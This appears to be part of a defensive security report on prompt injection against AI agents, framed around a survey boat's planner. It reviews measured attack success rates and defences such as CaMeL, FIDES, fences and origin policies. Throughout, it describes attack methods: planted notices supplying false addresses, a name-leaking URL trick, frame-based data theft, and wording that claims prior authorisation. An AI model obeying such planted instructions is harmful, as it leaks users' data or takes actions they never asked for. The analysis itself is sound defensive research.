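### How well current commercial models resist

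A single percentage for a commercial model means little unless the reader also knows the surface through which the agent reads and acts (such as a browser, a programming environment or a computer desktop), how many attempts the attacker had, and which safeguards were running outside the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives all three. The table shows its results for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. The safeguards in the coding and desktop tests were "probes", classifiers that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The safeguard in the browser test was "auto mode", which combines probes with a second classifier that can block dangerous actions.

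| Surface and attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40 scenarios broken) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Coding, 200 attempts | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Desktop, 200 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Desktop, 200 attempts | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
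| Browser, 10 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browser, 10 attempts | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on every surface, but a more capable model isn't always better at resisting attacks. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above Opus 5 in areas such as exploiting software flaws, but in only 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5.

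An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, was tested in Anthropic's browser extension against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% without added safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. Anthropic has since changed the test, so the increase from 8.0% to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that the later model was worse.

Anthropic compares its models with other companies' models on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, desktop use and tool use. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts, and 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts. The corresponding rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

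Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards. The 1,130 attacks came from a competition against earlier models, and the organisers kept those that worked on several of those models. None of the attacks had been adapted to Opus 5, so a determined attacker would probably succeed against it more often than the 0.2% measured.

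Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as relayed by Damianakis and Psounis, shows how much the choice of attack matters. In tests of agents using tools, the smaller model Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios. That fell to 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique, text that imitates the structure of a conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not pursue it far enough. Damianakis and Psounis don't say which safeguards were running.

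Damianakis and Psounis also ran their own tests on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, using AgentDojo's simulated tool tasks and Anthropic's programming interface with default settings. They ran four adaptive attack programs, some with as many as 601 attempts per scenario, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios. On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, their own program succeeded in more than 70%. An operator who wants to run the planner on the boat's own computers would need an open model, which may be much easier to attack.

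A model trained to resist planted instructions in one kind of input can still follow them in another. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that early versions learned to recognise planted instructions in tool output but, as a result, became more likely to follow them in text that a user pasted in. The boat's operator could trigger the same fault by pasting a port notice that contains planted instructions into a message to the planner.

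### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, this gives about 3.0% for 15 attempts and 86% for 1,000. But the measured figure for 15 attempts was 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The attempts were therefore not independent, as other tests also show.

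| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's current benchmark, no added safeguards | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, same benchmark, no added safeguards | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark, public service | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older tool-use benchmark, added safeguards not specified | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
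| Opus 4.6, desktop, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also reports 57.1% for 200 attempts with safeguards.

This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the desktop test of Opus 5 without safeguards, all the successful attempts were in one of the 14 scenarios. The overall success rate of 0.54% therefore corresponds to about 7.6% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

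A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one situation in 30 is vulnerable, that each attempt there succeeds 6% of the time, and that attacks never work in the other 29. A single attempt would then succeed 0.2% of the time on average, and at least one of 15 attempts in the same situation would succeed 2.0% of the time, which matches both figures measured for Opus 5. Yet even with 1,000 attempts in the same situation, an attacker would succeed only 3.3% of the time, because the other 29 situations are not vulnerable.

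If each of the 1,000 attempts meets a different situation, chosen at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 86%. The right calculation therefore depends on who is exposed. A planted page read by 1,000 different agents, each working on its own task, would hijack two of them on average, and the attacker may not care which two. Someone who wants to hijack this particular boat can succeed only if its situation is a vulnerable one.

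Suppose the attacker has put text on a harbour page that the boat reads every hour for nine days. If the 216 readings were independent, the attack would have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. In the invented example, the chance would be about 3%. The true figure might lie between these, since the boat's situation changes during the mission, but only partly from one hour to the next. It could also be higher if the attacker knows the boat's model and has practised on it. Reading the page twice a day would reduce the number of readings to 18.

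The main danger is an attacker who knows which pages the boat will read. Injections it comes across by chance matter much less. At the frequency Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, a boat fetching random pages would come across an explicit injection about once in 570 missions. If 0.2% of those injections succeeded, the boat would be hijacked about once in 285,000 missions.

### Has anyone solved it for browsers?

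When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that prompt injection might no longer be a problem for agents that use a browser. The claim rests on the result in the table above, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each.

That result is for Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork product with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks on the same model succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Auto mode reduced the number of scenarios with successful attacks from 71 to none for Mythos 5, and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8. The zero for Opus 5 is therefore mainly evidence that the classifiers work, and only partly that the model has learned to ignore planted instructions. The boat's planner would get the same protection only if its designers could add equivalent classifiers. They would also want to know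 how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions, which the results don't include.

Even for the tested product, 129 scenarios can't establish a success rate of zero for attacks. If they were a random sample of the scenarios the product will face, attacks could still succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic chose scenarios with high-quality attacks that the model was sure to see, so the rate should be lower in ordinary browsing. An attacker with 200 attempts, as in the coding test, might succeed more often.

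OpenAI took the opposite view in December 2025, when it conceded, according to The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It later described the attacks as confidence tricks, which supports that concession, since nobody expects to make people or programs immune to every lie. OpenAI says the model's training stops most of the attacks it knows of that try to steal information from ChatGPT. For the rest, it relies on a check that looks for private information about to leave the conversation and either blocks the transfer or asks the user. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google likewise expects no single defence to solve the problem entirely.

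The NCSC gives a similar warning because language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions. Its argument rules out any guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in what it reads, however well the model scores on tests. But it doesn't show that the success rate of attacks must stay high, and the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that it need not.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic measured how often certain attacks worked on one product, while OpenAI and the NCSC are talking about every possible attack. A very low failure rate may be good enough for drafting emails with a user checking them, but the designers of a planner that can order the engines stopped off a lee shore would also have to ask what happens when the model does follow a malicious instruction.

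## Can the part that decides be kept from reading untrusted content?

Training makes the survey boat's planner less likely to obey a hostile port notice, but the planner still reads the notice. Designers can instead build the system so that the planner never sees it. The planner then can't follow the notice's instructions, even if it would have obeyed them after reading them.

### One model plans, another reads

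Willison (2023) proposed an early design of this kind, the dual-model pattern, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model, the planner, has access to tools and takes instructions only from the user. The other, the reader, processes untrusted content and has no tools, and designers should assume that an attacker could take it over at any time. An ordinary program without a language model passes material between the two and carries out the planner's actions. Willison calls this program the controller, but this report calls it the dispatcher to avoid confusion with the boat's autopilot.

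The dispatcher stores untrusted text in named variables. The planner can use a variable's name in its commands but can't see the contents. Suppose the operator tells the boat to email its arrival time to the harbour office, using the address in today's port notice. In a comment under the notice, an attacker has ordered every vessel to steer to a certain position and wait there. The attacker has also listed their email address there as the office's new one.

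1. The planner tells the dispatcher to fetch the notice and store it as NOTICE.
2. The dispatcher does so and reports only that the download is complete.
3. The planner tells the dispatcher to have the reader find the office's email address in NOTICE, and to store the answer as ADDRESS.
4. The reader reads the whole notice, including the attacker's comment. It can't steer the boat, so the most it can do is give a bad answer. The dispatcher stores the answer without showing it to the planner.
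5. The planner tells the dispatcher to send "Arriving at 14:00" to ADDRESS. The dispatcher fills in the stored address and sends the message.

The order to steer and wait fails, even if the reader would have obeyed it. The false address works. The planner is right to have the boat send its arrival time, but the message goes to the attacker because the attacker supplied the address.

Willison lets the planner see the reader's answer only if it is one of a fixed set of categories and the dispatcher has confirmed this. Any other answer counts as contaminated, even after another model has rewritten it, because a planted instruction may survive the rewriting.

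An operator can break the separation by pasting a hostile notice into a request, since the planner treats whatever the operator writes as trusted input. Programmers can also break it by accident. For example, if a message fails and the dispatcher sends the planner an error that quotes the contents of ADDRESS, the reader's text reaches the planner. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

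### CaMeL writes the program first

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, deals with the false address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design. The planner turns the user's request into a complete program, in a restricted form of the programming language Python, without seeing any untrusted content. The boat's program might look like this:

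```
notice = get_port_notice()
address = ask_reader("Find the harbour office's address",
                     notice, output=EmailAddress)
send_message(to=address, body="Arriving at 14:00")
```

The second command requires the reader to return something in the form of an email address. The reader therefore can't return an order to wait, but it can return a false address.

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program step by step. It tracks which variables each value came from, and tags the value with its original source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the operator's policies. The operator might always let the boat fetch a notice, but let it send a message only to a trusted recipient. In this program, `address` came from `notice`, which strangers can write to, so the interpreter stops and asks for approval unless the address is on the operator's list.

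The reader's job is easier than the planner's, so a smaller model can do it, perhaps on the boat's own computers. Small open models may be easier to hijack, but a hijacked reader can do less harm than a hijacked planner. A company that runs the planner on its servers would see the operator's requests but not the data the tools return.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, the simulated agent tasks described above. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, the attacks it was designed to stop.

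That range excludes attacks that only change text. If the operator asks for a summary of the port notice and the attacker gets the reader to write a false one, no tool call breaks a policy. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges as a limitation.

### How FIDES combines labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. FIDES labels every piece of data and checks the labels at each tool call.

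A label can consist of two sets, the people who may read the data (*R*) and the people who could have written it (*W*). When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

(*R*₁, *W*₁) ⊔ (*R*₂, *W*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *W*₁ ∪ *W*₂).

Only people who may read both pieces may read the result, and anyone who could have written either piece could have influenced it. Suppose only the operator and the client may read the survey, and only the operator could have written it. Anyone may read the port notice, and the harbour authority or a member of the public could have written it. A report that uses both gets this label:

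| Data | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Operator, client | Operator |
| Port notice | Anyone | Harbour authority, public |
| Report based on both | Operator, client | Operator, harbour authority, public |

A language model's output gets the combined label of everything in its input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the answer. Once an ordinary planner reads one port notice, all its later output is therefore untrusted. Biba's low-water mark policy had the same problem.

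FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables only when the data would change the label of what the planner has read so far. For example, if a notice's time of issue comes from a trusted source, the planner can see the time while the notice's text remains hidden. The planner can also have a separate model with no tools answer a question about the hidden text and store the answer in another variable.

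Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for tool calls. The first allows an action with consequences only if the choice of tool and all its inputs are trusted. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Designers can relax the first policy for particular inputs. For instance, the boat's policy might require a trusted recipient but allow the body of the message to quote a port notice. FIDES would block the message to the attacker's address, because that address came from the notice, but allow one to an address the operator loaded in port.

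The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o, using a fixed attack whose author knows the agent's tools. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary planner and with a planner that can pass variables but never read their contents. The percentages show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
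| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only, with label checks | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than the basic planner when both have label checks. Averaged equally across the four environments, FIDES with checks completed about 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the ordinary planner without any protection. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES's score for travel rose from 41% to 68%.

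The zeros also depend on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks and 20 on the ordinary planner with checks. After inspecting these cases, the researchers excluded those where the policy had blocked the call or permitted the action, or where the attack had changed only text. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker may still have changed a message's content.

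The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A boat's designers don't have a list of attacks to work from. They might label the radio log as trusted because the boat's own equipment writes it, forgetting that it includes text broadcast by other ships. Narisetty and colleagues say that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

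### Relative security

Labels and policies have to specify what an agent may disclose. Dongol's relative security needs no such policy and instead compares the agent with a copy that never obeys untrusted content. Both follow the same plan, which the planner fixes before the agent reads any untrusted content, and both run under the same monitor, a trusted program that allows or denies each tool call.

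Suppose an agent runs twice with the same attacker's text but with different secrets, σ₁ and σ₂. If the attacker sees a difference between the runs, the agent leaks the pair (σ₁, σ₂). The agent has relative security if, for every such pair,

agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ reference leaks (σ₁, σ₂).

Relative security allows a leak if the attacker could have got the same information from the reference copy, even with a different text. Suppose the boat's plan is to send its arrival time to anyone who offers a berth. An attacker who instead plants the instruction "send your arrival time" learns nothing that a berth offer wouldn't have revealed, so the agent passes the test even though it obeyed a planted instruction. If the attacker adds "and include the server password", the agent fails, because no berth offer would make the reference copy send the password.

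The basic definition can miss an injection that reveals much more than the original plan would. Suppose the boat's plan is to tell a caller whether a guessed access code is right. An attacker could then tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. An injection that makes the boat send the whole code therefore adds no leak under this definition, although it saves the attacker all the guessing. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference's input can't depend on the secret, and the boat fails it.

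### Where to put the fence

A fence is a monitor that withdraws certain tools from an agent once the agent has read untrusted content. Dongol's fence theorem applies to agents whose model both reads untrusted content and can request tools. Such an agent has relative security if the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. This holds for any plan, however readily the model obeys injected instructions.

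The proof compares the agent with its reference copy step by step. Until the first untrusted read, the two behave identically. After that, the agent may make extra calls, but the monitor denies each one with no visible effect. The reference copy waits during those steps, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. The proof-checking program Isabelle verified the argument.

Dongol gives three examples that differ in when the agent loses the tool that sends messages. In the boat's version, the agent has to read a port notice and load the client's survey, and an injection can make it call only that tool.

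| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the notice, load the survey, withdraw sending | The survey and anything already in memory |
| Middle | Read the notice, withdraw sending, load the survey | Anything already in memory, such as a password |
| Early | Withdraw sending, read the notice, load the survey | Nothing, because the monitor denies the message |

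The middle fence stops the boat from sending anything once it has loaded the survey. Before then, the model could still obey the notice and send whatever the boat kept from an earlier session.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injected program that can change stored values might put a password into a variable that the plan later sends. Dongol has a separate theorem for programs whose changes the system discards.
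- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The model can't reach a tool or an untrusted source except through the monitor, and the attacker can't see denied calls.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing. A difference in the number of messages doesn't by itself count as a leak.

The theorem does not cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. It also does not cover agents that choose each step as they go, because there is no fixed plan to compare them with.

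If the fence goes up early, the boat can't send its own arrival message either. If the monitor gives the tool back while the notice is still in the model's input, the model can obey the notice. The boat therefore has to start a fresh session first, which clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content, including the planner's notes. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory, and the instruction caused leaks in later conversations. The remedy is to treat loading the memory as another untrusted read, which raises the fence again.

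Relative security covers leaks but not hijacking, where an injection makes an agent do something harmful without revealing anything. An order to wait at a certain position might not leak anything, so passing the test wouldn't show that the boat is safe from such an order. The designers could also put the steering command behind the fence, but then the boat couldn't change course after its first notice until it started a new session.

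The test also doesn't measure usefulness. A monitor that denies every call passes it, because neither copy of the agent can then send anything. Dongol points out that designers have to check separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### What a corrupted reader can still do

Even when the planner never sees untrusted content, an attacker may be able to corrupt the reader's answers. Dongol tests three agents of this kind. In the first, the reader is given private notes and a stranger's email and writes a reply, which the agent sends. The reader can't call tools, but an instruction planted in the email can make it quote the notes in the reply, so the agent sends them to the attacker.

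The second agent has tags like CaMeL's. The reply counts as private because one of its sources was private, so the monitor blocks it. This stops the leak, but it also stops every legitimate reply. If the boat's reader sees the client's survey while answering the harbour office, the boat can't send the answer. The plan should therefore give the reader only the material it needs for each question.

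In the third, the plan sends a fixed "1" or "0", depending on the reader's answer. Both values are public, so the message passes the tag check. But an attacker can make the reader base its answer on the private notes, and so learn one bit about them. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags a value according to the conditions that led to it, which should close this channel, but Dongol didn't model it. FIDES leaves a similar channel open because its formal guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the order of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because they consider noninterference too restrictive for a useful agent.

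A corrupted answer can also cause harm without leaking anything. Suppose the operator permits the boat to book any berth the harbour offers. The reader might pass on the wrong berth number, and the planner would book it through the right tool with the right harbour. A stricter policy could require the number to come from a trusted source, but the boat had to look it up from untrusted content, so this policy would prevent the booking.

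### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that one fixed sequence of actions can complete, whatever the data, from tasks where the right actions depend on the data. The boat can plan the message to the harbour office before it reads the notice. But when the operator tells it to take the west channel if the notice closes the east one, it can't choose a channel until it has read the notice. Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo but about 44% of the banking tasks, where an agent may have to read a bill and make the payment it specifies.

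A program can allow for alternatives that the planner foresees. In FIDES, the planner can use the separate model to check whether the notice closes the east channel, then read the answer, which must be yes or no. That answer can influence the route only under FIDES's exception for yes/no answers, and an attacker can still choose the channel. Costa and colleagues left such answers out of their AgentDojo test because most of the tasks didn't need them.

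A notice may also require vessels to take steps that nobody foresaw, such as reading another page, requesting a slot through a form, and entering a code that arrives by email. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL, on a new benchmark of open-ended tasks in shopping, the programming site GitHub and daily life. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, later included a comparison on that benchmark, in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks with GPT-4o-mini. *DRIFT* attributes this to CaMeL's design, which struggles when the steps aren't known in advance. The small model may also have contributed, since CaMeL requires its planner to write a correct program. None of the defences in the comparison did well.

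Designers often deal with such tasks by having a person approve the next action. Willison doubts that this works well, because users who see constant requests learn to click "OK" without reading. Approval can also be too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, it applies to the next message, whatever that message contains. A planted instruction can make the system send private data first, which uses up the approval, and the monitor then blocks the message the user wanted to send. If the approval covers one exact message, only that message can go out, though its timing can still reveal a little about private data. The boat's operator should therefore approve the full text and the recipient, and check the recipient against a source other than the notice.

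### An adaptive test of a defence outside the model

Most published results for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems come from fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that many earlier defences also looked strong under such testing until Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty's group published an adaptive test of Progent, a defence that allows or blocks tool calls according to rules about the tool and its inputs. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can update them in response to what the tools return.

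The team, from a company developing security tools for agents, aimed its attack at the model that writes the rules. The planted text described the malicious action as necessary and already authorised, to get the model to add a rule permitting it. The agent and the rule-writing model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The test used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and the team repeated it three times.

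| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks can't show whether Progent works, because the attacks failed there even without a defence. Progent reduced the standard attack's average success rate on the other tasks from about 39% to about 6%, and the adaptive attack succeeded about 4% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

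Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template by hand, so their attack was much weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. They suspect that the template's reassuring wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, which would explain why the attack did worse than the standard one on the Slack tasks. Their three runs gave similar results, but all used the same tasks and settings, so they don't show that Progent would do as well elsewhere. They call the findings preliminary, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

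The test didn't include CaMeL or FIDES, whose checks depend on where data came from, not how the text is worded. More persuasive wording might corrupt the reader, but it wouldn't change the label on the reader's answer. An attacker would probably do better to look for a mislabeled source, an overly broad policy, or a harmful action that the policy permits, such as booking the wrong berth. Narisetty and colleagues next plan to test attacks that use only permitted actions.

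## Does this separation work on the open web, and what does it cost?

CaMeL and FIDES depend on tools that each do one known thing. An email tool sends email, for example, and the messages it fetches name a sender, which the system can use to label them. A browser's main tool, by contrast, is a click, which may follow a link or delete an account, depending on what the site's programmers attached to the button. A page can also mix text from several sources, such as a harbour authority's notice, strangers' comments and an advertisement.

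The survey boat can't protect its planner by hiding every web page from it. To book a berth on a harbour's website, the planner has to find the booking button, which is on the same page as strangers' comments. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this the web entanglement problem in *Prismata*. A defence has to separate the site's own structure from strangers' text before it can judge what a click would do, but that text may manipulate whatever does the separating.

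### What the same-origin policy does, and why an agent undoes it

Browsers already keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin from reading or changing content from another unless the other allows it. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. For example, the policy stops a malicious site in one tab from reading the balance on a bank's site in another. It also covers frames, areas of a page that display content from another address, such as an advertisement.

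The same-origin policy restricts the code on web pages but not the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent in the browser acts in the user's place, often with access to the accounts the user is logged in to. An attacker who gets the agent to obey planted text can therefore have it copy data from one site to another without breaking the policy.

The security company Trail of Bits attacked several unnamed agentic browsers with planted text. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* gives the text for one attack, which told the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, find the user's name, put it in front of "wikipedia.org" and open the resulting address. No such page exists, but looking up the address reveals the name to anyone who can watch unencrypted lookups.

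Trail of Bits proposes extending the policy to agents by recording which origins have contributed to the current session. An agent that has read nothing may contact any site. After reading from one origin, it may contact only that origin, and after reading from two, it may contact none, because nobody can tell which one influenced its output. Once the boat had read a forecast and a port notice from different sites, it couldn't send its arrival time to either until it started a new session.

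*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) presents SOPGuard, a working system for an open-source agentic browser. SOPGuard reduced violations of the policy to zero on its developers' own benchmark. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%, with no significant loss of usefulness.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that the boundary between origins is the wrong one to guard. SOPGuard asks the user for approval when data would go to a different origin. In one test, the agent had to check a discount on one site against the usual price on another, which required taking a product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. In another test, a planted message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile there. SOPGuard never asked for approval, because the data stayed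 within one origin, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

### The University of Washington test

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode, which made eight configurations. Their test pages contained statements from an invented person called Alice. The main page mentioned that she liked cats, and a frame from another origin mentioned horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked about the page, it had read across the boundary between origins.

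| Configuration | Reads frames from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, no Agent Mode | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No |
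| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

The last four didn't read frames from the page's own origin either, which is stricter than the policy requires. Edge was less strict about tabs, and its agent read other open sites without asking permission. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page.

The researchers carried out a complete data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. Instructions on a page directed the agent to summarise everything on it, including the frame, and type the summary into a form that automatically sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, using the frame to steal data from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because a frame may hold an advertisement that the site's owner has never seen.

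The other three browsers that read frames had the same abilities, but their models refused the planted instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. They used deliberately simple injections, and OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include an end-to-end injection attack. They also couldn't always tell whether an agent was unable or unwilling to do something. The companies have had eight months to change their products.

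In their advice for users, Roesner and Kohlbrenner rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as safer but more limited. Those three wouldn't fill in a form, so they couldn't have booked the boat's berth.

### How Chrome limits its agent

Google published its design for Chrome's agent shortly before the test. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the planner reads web pages, so Google assumes that planted text can mislead it and relies on later steps for protection.

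A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks every action the planner proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. If the user wanted a T-shirt and the planner proposes changing a password, the critic should veto the change without having read the page that caused the proposal.

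Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function with no access to web content sorts origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Frames from unrelated origins are kept from the model, which excludes most advertisements. Any URL the model writes itself must match a known public URL, which should stop the Wikipedia trick. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before the agent makes a payment or sends a message.

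The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act. This may be why the Washington test, a few weeks later, found Chrome's agent reading frames from other origins. Parker doesn't report how often attacks succeed or how often the checks interrupt legitimate work. Google has still explained more than some competitors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented containment for Perplexity's Comet beyond measures against prompt injection.

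The critic would probably miss an attack that fits the task. If a comment on the harbour's site causes the planner to book berth 14 instead of berth 4, the critic would probably allow the booking because it is still at the right harbour.

### Hiding the parts that strangers write

A defence can remove strangers' text from the page before the planner sees it, instead of checking the planner's actions afterwards. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) do this in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, using marks that the site's owner adds to the page's code. A placeholder such as "user comment" replaces each marked part, and the menus and buttons stay. When the planner needs information from a hidden part, it sends a question to a reader, which may reply only with yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

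The team tested the method on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built sites. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, and the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the planner had less clutter to process. On a copy of the programming site GitLab, the masked agent failed when the answer was free text, such as what feature a user had requested. It completed these tasks when the reader could return text that the user had approved.

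Masking stops planted instructions, but a corrupted reader can still return a wrong answer of the right type, as with CaMeL and FIDES. For example, it could return "yes" when the planner checks whether a berth is deep enough, even though the berth is too shallow.

The marks are also a weak point. Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest site owner, and found that 15 to 30 rules per site covered the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. For sites whose owners add no marks, they had a language model infer them from the page's code after deleting all the text, so that planted text couldn't influence the result. Compared with hand-made labels, the model missed no kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, but it missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, and a single missed kind is enough for an attacker to exploit.

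### Prismata's attempt to do without the site's help

Prismata also works without marks from the site's owner. A web page is a tree, in which a section contains boxes and a box may contain a button. For each button, link or form field, Prismata uses a language model to decide whether the user's task needs that control. The model receives only the task and the chain of elements from the top of the page down to the control, so a comment elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.

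The remaining controls are inside other users' content, such as a reply button within a comment. For these, Prismata borrows from Biba's integrity model. It moves down the tree one level at a time and fixes each level's label before revealing the next. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything below as other users' content without reading it. Each control gets the lower of the two permissions, and ordinary code disables or removes whatever the planner may not use.

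Villa and colleagues checked how often real pages suit this method. Among 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 pages, only 1,086 (1.2%) had a control beneath them in the tree, and 94 (0.1%) had one with no warning sign above it. Language models sorted the content, so the counts include any mistakes they made.

The team then tested Prismata with GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites, and added pop-ups designed to get an agent to click.

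| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

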